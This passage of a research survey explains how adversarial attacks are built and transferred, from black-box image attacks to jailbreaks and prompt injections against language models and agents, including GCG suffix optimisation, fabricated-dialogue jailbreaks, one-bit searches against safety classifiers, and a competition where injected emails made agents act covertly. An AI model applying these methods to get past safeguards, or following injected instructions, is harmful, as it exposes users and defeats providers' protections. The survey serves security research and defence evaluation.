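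Mao and colleagues also tested noise by shifting every pixel by the same amount, up or down at random. They tried new patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they reached 1,000 attempts. The resulting pictures caused errors 39.1% of the time on Google's service, 36.7% on Baidu's, 25.4% on Alibaba's and 16.5% on Amazon's. Many gradient-based attacks that could change each pixel by no more than the same amount did worse. An error on a commercial service may therefore show only that the service is sensitive to noise, not that it shares a specific weakness with the surrogate.

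Getting a chosen label from a commercial service is difficult but possible. In 2016, Liu and colleagues sent Clarifai, another image-recognition company, pictures designed to get a chosen label. They judged that the label returned was close to the chosen one for 2% of the pictures built on one model and 18% of those built on four. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) describes pictures of a hamster and an arctic fox, built on a single surrogate given extra training for the purpose, that Google's service labelled as corn. These tests are several years old, so their success rates are a poor guide to current services.

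### Jailbreaks and shared representations

The arithmetic for pictures doesn't fully apply to text, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. But language models may share weaknesses for a similar reason. A language model converts a prompt into internal representations, long lists of numbers that it uses to produce a response. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) suggests that jailbreaks exploit flaws in these representations, and that models with similar representations are therefore vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

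The study compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model was given the same 10,000 harmless instructions, and for each instruction the researchers recorded the 100 others whose representations in that model were closest to it. The similarity score for two models is the number of these neighbour links found in both, divided by the number found in at least one, so it is higher when the models group the instructions in similar ways.

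The researchers then applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and sent all 10,329 prompts to every model ten times. Another model scored each response from 0 to 1 according to how much harmful help it gave. The researchers defined a prompt's strength as its average score on the surrogate, and counted it as successful on the target if at least one of its ten responses there scored 0.5 or higher. To measure how well strength predicted success, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger than a randomly chosen one that failed, which would be 0.5 if strength had no predictive value.

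An attack's strength on one model predicted its success on another well for all the most similar pairs of models. Results varied for dissimilar pairs, and some jailbreaks worked on both models in those pairs too. The relationship was tighter when both models had at least 14 billion parameters. However, similar models often come from the same developer, which may have used the same data and safety training for both, so the correlation alone doesn't show that similar representations cause attacks to transfer.

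Angell and colleagues therefore tried to make models more similar. In three cases, they trained a surrogate from one family to imitate a target from another, using the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also mixed in some of the surrogate's own refusals so that it would keep refusing. The two models' representations became more alike. Jailbreaks that worked on the surrogate became more effective on the target, as did new jailbreaks that the researchers computed with white-box access to the surrogate. This is a live-access attack because the surrogate learns from the target's answers.

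This is better evidence than the correlation, but it covers only three pairs, and imitation may have changed more than the representations. *One Leak Away* (2025) offers some support from fine-tuned models. It trained a simple predictor on the internal representations of a public Llama 2 model. The predictor was about 75% accurate or better at predicting whether a jailbreak would transfer to a fine-tuned version that was not used in its training. That result covers models with a common ancestor, where shared weaknesses are least surprising.

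Angell and colleagues' main experiment used single prompts, so it doesn't cover jailbreaks that develop over a conversation. It also tested models without the separate classifiers that protect many commercial products. Their measure of prediction shows only whether the stronger jailbreaks are the ones that transfer, so it can be high even if very few jailbreaks work on the target.

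## Building an attack by querying the target

An attacker who can query the target doesn't need a surrogate that makes the same mistakes, because the target's own answers show whether a change to the input helped. *Blacklight* (2020), a paper on detecting such attacks, points out that the number of queries needed depends largely on how much each answer reveals. Some image services return a score for every label, and others return only the top label. A safeguard on a chatbot may reveal only whether it blocked the request.

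### Estimating a gradient from scores

If a classifier returns scores, the attacker can work out the error J for any picture but can't compute its gradient, since that takes the parameters. The attacker can measure the gradient instead, by raising one value in the picture slightly, then lowering it slightly, and comparing the errors. For the i-th value,

gᵢ ≈ [J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where h is a small step and eᵢ is a change of one unit to that value alone. Mathematicians call this a finite difference. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three for each pixel, so one gradient costs 6,144 queries, and an attack normally needs many gradients. For a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, one gradient costs 536,406.

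Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cut the cost by changing all the values at once, in random patterns:

g ≈ (1 / 2nh) × Σ [J(x + h·uᵢ) − J(x − h·uᵢ)] · uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a random pattern covering the whole picture, and n is the number of patterns. The bracket measures how steeply the error rises along one pattern. This slope is the pattern's weight in the sum, and it is negative if the error falls. With 50 patterns, each added to the picture once and subtracted once, an estimate takes 100 queries whatever the size of the picture.

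This estimate is crude. With 50 patterns and a picture of 3,072 values, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about 0.13. For the larger picture it is about 0.014, no better than the 0.01 to 0.04 that Liu and colleagues measured between separately trained ImageNet classifiers. But the attacker draws new patterns at every step, so the errors tend to cancel out over a long search. The errors in a surrogate's gradient are more persistent because they come from real differences between the surrogate and the target.

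Ilyas and colleagues tested the method on an ImageNet classifier. For each of 1,000 pictures, they tried to get a randomly chosen wrong label without changing any value by more than 5% of its range. They succeeded for 99.2% of the pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to estimate a single gradient one value at a time.

Later attacks needed fewer queries. *Prior Convictions* (2018) uses the fact that the gradient changes little from one step to the next and tends to have similar values at neighbouring pixels. An attacker who has a surrogate can use its gradient to guide the estimate of the target's gradient, as in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019).

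### Searching without a gradient

The attacker can also make random changes and keep the ones that help, without using the gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering the colour values in each by the full permitted amount. It then repeatedly picks a square at random, shifts the colour values inside it up or down by the same amount, and keeps the change if the model's scores move in the attacker's favour. The squares shrink as the search goes on. Squares work better than scattered pixels because image classifiers examine a picture in small square patches.

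With the same 5% limit on changes, and with any wrong label counting as success, the attack needed an average of 197, 73 and 31 queries on three ImageNet classifiers, with medians of 24, 11 and 1. It failed on at most 0.3% of pictures within 10,000 queries. On the third classifier, the opening stripes were enough for at least half the pictures. The attacker had learned nothing from the target by then, so those were offline attacks that worked on their first submission. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 11,550 queries above, because getting a chosen label is much harder.

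Random search can work better than a gradient attack that uses the model's parameters. Some training methods leave a model with gradients that are poor guides for an attacker, although small changes to the input can still cause mistakes. On one adversarially trained digit classifier, a white-box gradient attack restarted 100 times left 36.0% of pictures correctly classified, while Square Attack, which uses random search, left 2.4%.

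Suya and colleagues found that, against neural networks, estimating gradients tends to work better when the attacker wants the smallest possible change to the input, and gradient-free search tends to work better when the change only has to stay within a fixed limit. Gradient-free search also works on models that have no gradient, such as decision trees.

### When the target returns only a label

Without scores, most small changes to a picture appear to do nothing, because the label stays the same until the picture crosses a boundary between labels. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore started with a picture that already had the label they wanted. To get a photograph of a cat labelled "Dalmatian", they began with a photograph of a Dalmatian. They made a small random change that kept it about as different from the cat photograph, then a small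 change that brought it closer, and kept the new picture only if the classifier still labelled it "Dalmatian". Repeating this moves the picture along the boundary until it looks like the cat.

Each answer also helps set the size of the next step. Up close, the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of small sideways steps should stay on the Dalmatian side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long.

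After about 10,000 queries, a human viewer would see only a cat in the picture. In tests where any wrong label would do, the method took far longer to make the change as small as it could, averaging 1.2 million queries on one ImageNet classifier. The resulting changes were about as small as those from the best gradient attacks, one of which needed only about seven evaluations of the model and 37 gradients.

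Ilyas and colleagues found a way to turn labels back into scores. They added random noise to a picture 50 times and counted how often the chosen label survived. A picture well inside the region for that label keeps it more often than one near the edge, so the count can stand in for a score, but every such score costs 50 queries. They compared three levels of feedback on the same classifier, trying for a chosen label each time:

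| What the classifier returned | Pictures given the chosen label | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores for all labels** | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| **The top label and its score** | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| **The top label only** | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding the scores multiplied the median number of queries by more than 200 but prevented few of the attacks. The label-only test used 100 pictures instead of 1,000, so its success rate is less precise. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still treats attacks that use scores as generally stronger and harder to defend against than those that use only labels.

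Both groups also attacked commercial services. Ilyas and colleagues altered a photograph of skiers until Google's image-recognition service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%, although the service returned scores only for a varying number of top labels and published no list of the others. They allowed each value in the image to change by up to 10% of its range. Brendel and colleagues fooled two Clarifai models, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only the name each model returned. Most of these changes had to be much larger than on the ImageNet classifiers, and some left slightly visible noise.

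The price of queries was an obstacle at the time. Ilyas and colleagues noted that Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one of its classifiers, so a million queries would cost at least $2,400.

### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

All these searches start again with each new picture. An attacker who plans to attack many pictures can instead use the queries to train a surrogate, then compute any number of attacks on it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed that this works when the target returns only labels.

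The researchers began with 100 handwritten digits, had the target label them, and trained a small network on the results. For each digit, they used the network's gradient to find the direction in which its output changed fastest, and made a new picture by moving the digit a short way in that direction. The target labelled the new pictures, and the researchers retrained the network on the enlarged set. Most queries therefore went to places where the label was likely to change, which matter most for copying the target's boundaries. Random noise was useless for this purpose. The set doubled each round, so six rounds took 6,400 queries.

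The first target was a classifier that the researchers had trained through an online service called MetaMind, whose workings they couldn't see. They built one surrogate starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, but MetaMind misclassified 78.72% of the 10,000 pictures they altered using it. A surrogate evidently doesn't have to be good at the task if its decision boundaries are close enough to the target's. Another surrogate, which started from 150 digits in a standard test set, raised the misclassification rate to 84.24%.

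Classifiers trained through Amazon's and Google's services were fooled more often. After 800 queries, simple surrogates produced altered pictures that Amazon's classifier got wrong 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. This attack used less than one query for every ten altered pictures, while Square Attack needs dozens or hundreds per picture.

However, these success rates are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on photographs. The researchers let every pixel value shift by up to 30% of its range, six times the limit in the ImageNet tests above, and digit classifiers are about the easiest image classifiers to copy.

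A surrogate can also get around defences that hide or flatten the target's gradient. Papernot and colleagues adversarially trained a digit classifier on changes of up to 15% of the pixel range, then attacked it with changes of 30%. It misclassified 10.12% of the pictures built with its own gradient and 38.54% of those built on a surrogate. When the training changes were also 30%, the surrogate attack succeeded only 1.31% of the time.

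Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, ran into the same problem a decade later. They trained classifiers by rewarding correct guesses, which left the gradients small and unstable. This training raised one small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box gradient attack from 5% to 56%. But adversarial images made using conventionally trained surrogates still fooled the new classifiers. These surrogates had learned from the same training data rather than from the target's answers, but they exposed the same weakness, because the classifiers still made mistakes that an attacker could no longer find by following their gradients.

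*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) compares training a copy on the target's answers with working out the target's parameters directly from those answers. Training can't reproduce a model exactly, because even small random differences in how graphics chips do arithmetic change the result. The direct method produced a copy that agreed with the target on every test image and every transferred adversarial example, which gives the attacker nearly white-box access. Scaling the method to large networks remained an open problem.

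Researchers now compare families of methods for copying language models. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tests six of them with the same number of queries. Some draw on a fixed pool of questions, so the attacker's queries need not depend on the target's answers, but an attack built on the resulting surrogate still counts as live-access.

Combining a surrogate model with a small number of queries per picture works well against current models that read images. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports a method that sends the target 121 queries per picture and succeeded in 97%, 85% and 70% of cases on three targets. It outperformed the methods that sent no queries and an older one that sent about 800. Live access therefore still improves on transfer alone, but the attacker may need only about a hundred queries per picture to benefit.

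### Adapting to a language model's defences

Changing one word in a prompt may change a language model's response unpredictably, so most live attacks on these models resemble random search more than gradient estimation. A person or program writes several candidate prompts, sees how the target responds, and uses the most promising ones to write the next batch.

Researchers who design defences have often tested them by replaying a fixed set of known attacks, without any such search. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how much this overstates a defence's strength. They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and chose for each the attack they thought most likely to break it. Most of the defences had originally shown attack success rates near zero, but the chosen attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

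The defences worked in quite different ways. Some added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some put a separate detector in front of it, and some relied on a secret test that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. The researchers had four ways of attacking them:

- a search in which one language model rewrote candidate attacks using feedback on earlier ones
- an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, with five tries per session and 32 sessions for each test case
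- a gradient attack, which they used on only one defence
- a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes

Two defences that emphasise the user's real request let through as few as 1% of the fixed prompt injections in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for AI agents. The search raised this rate to more than 95%. For a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors, including Google's commercial product Model Armor, failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

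Some of this increase is probably due to the extra attempts a search allows, not to learning from the target's answers. The researchers also gave their attacks whatever access suited them, including a detector's confidence score, which a commercial service might not reveal. They tested whether each defence could be broken, not what resources an attacker would need, and they warn against ranking the defences by these figures.

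Results against one defence, MELON, give some idea of how much an attacker gains from knowing the design. MELON runs an agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless substitute, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about how it worked and 95% of the time with it, so most of the success didn't depend on knowing the design.

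On a selection of the tests, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. The competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded to each attempt, and hundreds of people can try many more ideas than one person.

The results undermine fixed attack sets as evidence that a defence is secure, but a defence that blocks 98% of the attacks already in circulation still protects against people who only replay them. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

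### One bit of feedback from deployed safeguards

A commercial safeguard may give an attacker much less information than these experiments did. If a classifier blocks requests, the attacker learns only whether each request was blocked. When nearly every attempt is blocked, it is hard to tell whether any came closer to succeeding than the others.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack could succeed using this one bit. The attack needed about 660,000 queries and roughly $330 to find working jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and roughly $210 for the classifier that screened requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. In more than 3,700 hours of earlier attempts, human testers had made only one fully successful attack on Anthropic's system.

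These searches used about as many queries as the old label-only attacks on images, but each query cost much less. AISI paid about 50 cents per 1,000 queries in one case and 26 cents in the other, while Clarifai charged $2.40 in 2018.

The low price is somewhat misleading. The searches triggered a great many flags, but AISI's accounts were exempt from bans. An ordinary customer would probably have lost the account long before finishing the search, so a real attacker would need a supply of new accounts or a provider that wasn't watching for patterns across requests. The dollar figures also leave out months of research. AISI withheld some details of the method, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help.

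In both cases the finished attack was universal, meaning it also worked on harmful questions that AISI hadn't used in the search. So anyone who obtained it could have reused it without repeating those hundreds of thousands of queries.

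## How well attacks transfer between language models

AISI built its jailbreaks by querying the systems it was trying to defeat. An attacker who can't send hundreds of thousands of queries has to build the attack on another model and hope that it transfers. Published estimates of how often attacks transfer between language models range from 0% to 90%. The estimates vary partly because the models differ, and partly because researchers replayed different attacks and counted successes differently.

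### One suffix for many requests

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, looked for a single string of text that anyone could add to the end of a forbidden request to make a model answer it. They built these suffixes using open-weight models and then tested them on commercial chatbots.

Language models write a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The researchers tried to make the model likely to open with a sentence that agrees to help and restates the request, because a model that has opened this way usually goes on to answer. They didn't target a complete harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and the answer to one request is no use for the next. Restating the request rules out suffixes that only get the model to agree to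 something else, such as telling a joke.

For a request x, a suffix s and an agreeing sentence y, the attacker wants to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(s) = −log p(y | x, s)

Here p(y | x, s) is the probability that the model opens its response with y, which is the product of the probabilities of y's tokens. To get one suffix that works widely, the researchers added up the same quantity over 25 requests and over two or four models:

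L(s) = Σₘ Σⱼ −log pₘ(yⱼ | xⱼ, s)

where m runs over the models and j over the requests. The sum over requests pushes the suffix towards universality. The sum over models should help it transfer, much as building each picture on four classifiers did for Liu and colleagues.

An attacker can't shift a token by a tiny amount, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which swaps are worth trying. At each step, the method, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), used it to list 256 promising replacements for each of the suffix's 20 tokens. It then drew 512 random swaps from those lists, ran each through the models and kept the best. Over 500 steps it tried 256,000 swaps, all on the researchers' own copies of the surrogates. Later papers use GCG as a standard test of defences.

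The researchers made two suffixes using two sizes of Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, and a third using Vicuna and a similar model called Guanaco. They then tried the suffixes with 388 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that each commercial model answered.

| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The request alone** | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
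| **With the better of the two Vicuna suffixes** | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| **With the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix** | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| **With any of four strings** | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The four strings in the last row are the three suffixes and a longer one that joins them. Trying them in turn amounts to a very short live search, so this row overstates what a single suffix made offline can do. For PaLM 2, the researchers also counted a request as answered if any of eight responses was harmful. The paper's text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, which don't match its table.

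Zou and colleagues point out that Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's responses. The surrogate was therefore partly a copy of GPT-3.5, made with queries sent before the attack began. This may explain much of the gap in attack success between the GPT models and Claude 2, although Claude's chat interface also seemed to filter some requests before they reached the model. Longer searches didn't always help. In one, success on the commercial models rose during the first half and then fell, probably because the suffix was becoming too closely fitted to the surrogates.

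A little live access made a large difference. One of the researchers spent at most 30 seconds rewording each request that GPT-3.5 still refused, and the model then answered nearly all of them.

### The same search on 13 open models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the search and tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open-weight models. They made three suffixes with each of three combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco. For each model, they measured how much adding a suffix raised the share of harmful requests it answered. They used the same requests to build and test the suffixes, which should have made success easier.

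The suffixes had some success on Guanaco 7B and another open model, MPT-7B. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average increase was zero. The developers of these three models had trained them for safety using comparisons between better and worse responses. Models trained only to imitate good responses, such as Vicuna, were generally much easier to attack, even if they refused plain harmful requests.

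Building suffixes directly on the resistant models didn't solve the problem. Suffixes made on Llama 2 13B raised that model's rate of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points. Suffixes made on the 7B version failed on the 13B version, and vice versa. Of three suffixes built on both versions at once, two got no harmful answers from either.

These results only partly conflict with the earlier ones. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little on GPT-4, and they note that OpenAI may have patched its models in the meantime. They conclude that the search doesn't reliably find suffixes that beat the resistant models, though they accept that such suffixes may exist. The two teams also reported results for open models differently. Zou and colleagues gave the best result from three suffixes, while Meade and colleagues gave the average of three.

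The follow-up study also gives a clearer example of universality without transferability than the backdoor phrases discussed earlier. Most suffixes built on the weaker models also worked on new harmful requests from other test sets, but the same kind of suffix had no effect on Llama 2 or Gemma.

### Newer attacks built on open models

In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (February 2026), Cui, Li and colleagues described UltraBreak, a single picture that an attacker can attach to any harmful request. They built it on one small open-weight model, Qwen2-VL-7B. At each of 1,300 steps they moved, rotated and resized the picture at random, and they penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so that the search couldn't depend on fine details that only Qwen2-VL-7B would pick up. They also rewarded responses close in meaning to the one they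 wanted, rather than requiring exact words.

On five other open-weight models, the picture raised the average share of requests answered in one test set from 6% to 52%. On one of the five, LLaVA, the picture added little to the effect of the text sent with it. That text, which told the model to list steps and open with a set phrase, got answers to 91% of the requests without any picture and 93% with it.

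UltraBreak did little to increase harmful answers from larger commercial models. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 24% of requests with no attack and 26% with UltraBreak. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 30% without the picture to 20% with it. All of these rates are even numbers, which would fit a test of 50 requests, so the increase on GPT-5 may be a single request. The high rates with no attack also suggest that many of the requests were mild or that the judge counted answers as harmful too readily. Cui and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to the difference in size between the surrogate and these targets. Attacks made on larger surrogates did transfer better in their tests on Qwen models, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ from a small Qwen model in many ways besides size.

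Text attacks have done somewhat better. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with jailbreak prompts written by a language model and improved them on Qwen2.5-14B. Their search adjusted the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model, which an attacker can change by tiny amounts, as with pixels. It then turned the result back into text, which lowered the success rate by about seven percentage points on average.

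Without further changes, the finished prompts succeeded 21% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30% on GPT-4.1, 36% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 41% to 61% on six small open-weight models. On those six, the starting prompts alone succeeded 16% to 35% of the time, so the search added roughly 20 to 28 percentage points. Some of the successes on Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also come from the starting prompts.

Wu and colleagues ran two versions of the search, one favouring prompts whose score stayed steady under small changes and the other favouring prompts whose score changed sharply. The steady prompts generally did better on the model they were built on, but the sensitive ones transferred at a higher rate to every target (25.5% against 16.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5). Angell and colleagues had found that a jailbreak's strength on one model often predicts its success on a similar one, but here the prompts that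 were generally stronger on the original model transferred less well.

Much higher figures come from an attack that gives the target a fabricated conversation. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write dialogues in which the assistant appears to have been helping for several turns and the last message contains the harmful request. The attacker sends the whole dialogue to the target in one query, which requires an interface that accepts ready-made assistant turns. The search ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with up to 100 attempts for each of 50 requests. A judge model scored every response from 0 to 5, and its comments guided the next attempt.

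The researchers then sent 40 dialogues with the top score, unchanged, to five closed models. They counted a score of 4 or more, meaning nearly complete instructions, as success.

| Target | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o mini** | 90% | 27.5% |
| **GPT-5** | 70% | 17.5% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 70% | 22.5% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 15% | 5% |

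The attacks on the closed models were generated offline, since the whole search ran on an open model. The judge was also gpt-oss-120b. The search selected for dialogues that scored highly with this judge, and the same judge was then used to assess whether they transferred, so any tendency to overrate certain responses would have inflated the scores in both steps. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased and leave human checks to later work.

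Prompt injections can transfer too, at least between closely related models. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) studied SecAlign, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. Their method, Checkpoint-GCG, uses copies of the model that its developer would save during this training. They found a suffix that worked on the least resistant copy, used it as the starting point for the next copy, and so on up to the fully trained model.

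A suffix built this way on a defended Llama 3 8B model worked in 63.9% of 198 test cases on a separately released model, Llama 3.1 8B with an updated version of the defence. Suffixes built on defended Mistral and Qwen models worked in none of the cases. An ordinary GCG suffix built on the Llama 3 model didn't transfer either, but it had also failed on the Llama 3 model itself. The test was easy for the attacker in one respect, because the planted instruction only asked the model to print a particular word.

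Outsiders don't normally have the intermediate copies, but Yang and colleagues showed that an attacker with both the undefended and defended versions of an open-weight model can make substitutes by blending their parameters in different proportions. With 51 blends, the attack succeeded in 18 of 20 cases on the defended Llama 3 model. Products fine-tuned from public models face a related risk, since *One Leak Away* found that transfer to such models was fairly predictable.

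### A competition and its replays

The largest set of replayed attacks comes from a competition that Gray Swan AI, an AI security company, ran with help from several AI developers, AISI and its American counterpart. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026).

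The competition had 41 scenarios, in which an agent used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox and has to use it to make the assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read. In most scenarios, the attack also had to leave no sign of a problem in the assistant's final response to the user. Code usually checked whether the assistant had taken the action, and a judge model scored the response.

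Contestants had advantages that real attackers often lack. They could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any classifiers, so the results are for the models alone.

Contestants made 8,648 successful attacks, about 3% of their attempts. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios of the two main rounds, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

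To study reuse, the researchers took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them once on every model, leaving out the screen-based scenarios for models that can't read images. The results were very lopsided:

- The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on 44% to 81% of tries on the other models.
- The 150 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on 12% to 69%.
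- Those from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 worked on more than 10% of tries on every other model except Claude Opus 4.5, where the rate was 1% to 5%.
- None of the 276 from Qwen3 VL, the model that gave way most often in the replays, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. On the more vulnerable models, 25% to 64% did.

The first set of rates comes from only 44 attacks, so its margin of error is about 12 to 15 percentage points. The pattern is too strong to be due to chance, but the exact percentages could easily have been different.

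Many attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally worked on. For the Claude and GPT models, the repeat success rate was at least 50%. This makes the cross-model rates harder to interpret, because an attack that works on another model 50% of the time may work just as often there as on its original model.

About 67 attacks, or 2.5% of the whole collection, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. At least 22 of those must have worked on it before, so fewer than 2% of the roughly 2,600 attacks made on other models worked on it.

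Contestants made all of these attacks with live access, and they could try an idea that had worked on one model against others. An attack listed under one model may therefore draw heavily on its author's experience with other models, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that this could inflate the transfer rates. The replays measure how well finished attacks can be reused, but they are weak evidence of how often someone without live access could have built them.

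Gemini 3 Pro is a partial exception because the researchers used it only in the replays, not in the competition. Contestants had developed none of the attacks against it, so for that model they were all generated offline. Of these attacks, 16% succeeded against it, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even that 16% comes from a collection containing only attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model.

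Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models with only small edits. A group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one contestant, presented the situation to the agent as a simulation. Together, they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The wording changed slightly from case to case, so this isn't strictly replay, but someone with the template would have needed little work to adapt it.

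### Why the results disagree

The simplest reason is that the percentages measure different things. The 86.6% on GPT-3.5 is the share of requests that at least one of four strings unlocked. The figures from Meade and colleagues are average increases over sending the request alone. Measured as an increase, the better Vicuna suffix added 26.5 points on GPT-4 in 2023, and UltraBreak added two points on GPT-5. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues did not subtract a baseline from their 70% on GPT-5. On gpt-oss-120b, the final message of their dialogues, sent without the fabricated conversation, scored 4 or more in 48% of cases, so rewording the request may account for some of the transfer.

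Replaying only successful attacks also raises the transfer rate. Suppose an attacker looks for jailbreaks for 100 requests on a surrogate, finds them for 40, and 70% of those transfer. The transfer rate is 70%, but the attacker has answers to only 28 of the 100 requests. In the competition, about 97% of attempts failed and so were not replayed. Selection can also lower the rate on a second try. A prompt that works one time in ten may be collected after one lucky success and will then usually fail, which probably explains some of the failed reruns.

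Transfer seems to depend heavily on the strength of the source model. Evidence comes from the competition and from Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, who also replayed dialogues among four open-weight models. Dialogues found on gpt-oss-120b, the hardest of the four to attack, succeeded on 46% to 72% of tries on the other three, while dialogues found on those three succeeded on only 2% to 24% of tries on gpt-oss-120b. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that simpler tricks work on weaker models.

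Differences in scenario difficulty could also explain the competition's results. Only a minority of scenarios produced successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, and those scenarios may have been easy to attack on every model. The Qwen3 VL attacks probably cover many more scenarios, including some in which no attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would distinguish between the two explanations. The results for fabricated dialogues are less open to this objection because the search had succeeded on at least 90% of the same 50 requests for every source model.

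A strong source model doesn't help if the search for attacks fails on it, as happened with the suffixes built on Llama 2. A model's strength also isn't the same as its size. Dialogues found on Llama 3.1 70B succeeded on 92% of tries against Qwen3 8B but only 8% against gpt-oss-20b, though both are much smaller than the Llama model.

The evidence is mixed on whether attacks transfer better within a model family. Checkpoint-GCG transferred within the Llama family and not into it from outside, but GCG suffixes didn't transfer between two sizes of Llama 2. JailBound's prompts, built on a Qwen model, did slightly worse on Qwen2.5-7B than on Mistral 7B. Dialogues from gpt-oss-120b worked about as well on Qwen3 8B as on gpt-oss-20b, and as well on Google's Gemini 3 Flash as on OpenAI's GPT-5. Transfer probably depends more on how much training two models have in common than on whether they share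 a name. The two Llama models in the Checkpoint-GCG test had closely related base models and nearly the same defence. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 came from different developers, but Vicuna was trained on GPT-3.5's responses.

Readable attacks may also transfer better than meaningless ones. A string of odd tokens can exploit a quirk of one model's parameters, whereas a false conversation or a forged notice exploits behaviors that developers deliberately build into all their models, such as following instructions and staying consistent with earlier turns. UltraBreak's image attacks provide some evidence for this. When Cui and colleagues removed the random movements and the smoothing, the picture had no visible structure and succeeded on an average of 30% of requests across four other models. With them, the picture contained shapes resembling letters and succeeded on 58%. Even the 2023 suffixes contained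 fragments of intelligible instructions. But readability can't fully explain transfer, since the Qwen3 VL attacks came from human contestants and none of them worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

The target's own training may matter more than any of this. Attacks succeeded least often against recent Claude models in the competition, in JailBound's main comparison and in the replayed dialogues, although the three studies used quite different attacks. Not every Claude model has been so resistant. In 2023, at least one of the four strings worked on Claude 1 for 47.9% of requests, slightly more than on GPT-4. Wu and colleagues caution that filters around a closed model could produce the same result as better training, and testers using a company's interface can't tell which is responsible.

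## Comparing the risks: cost, exposure, skill and scale

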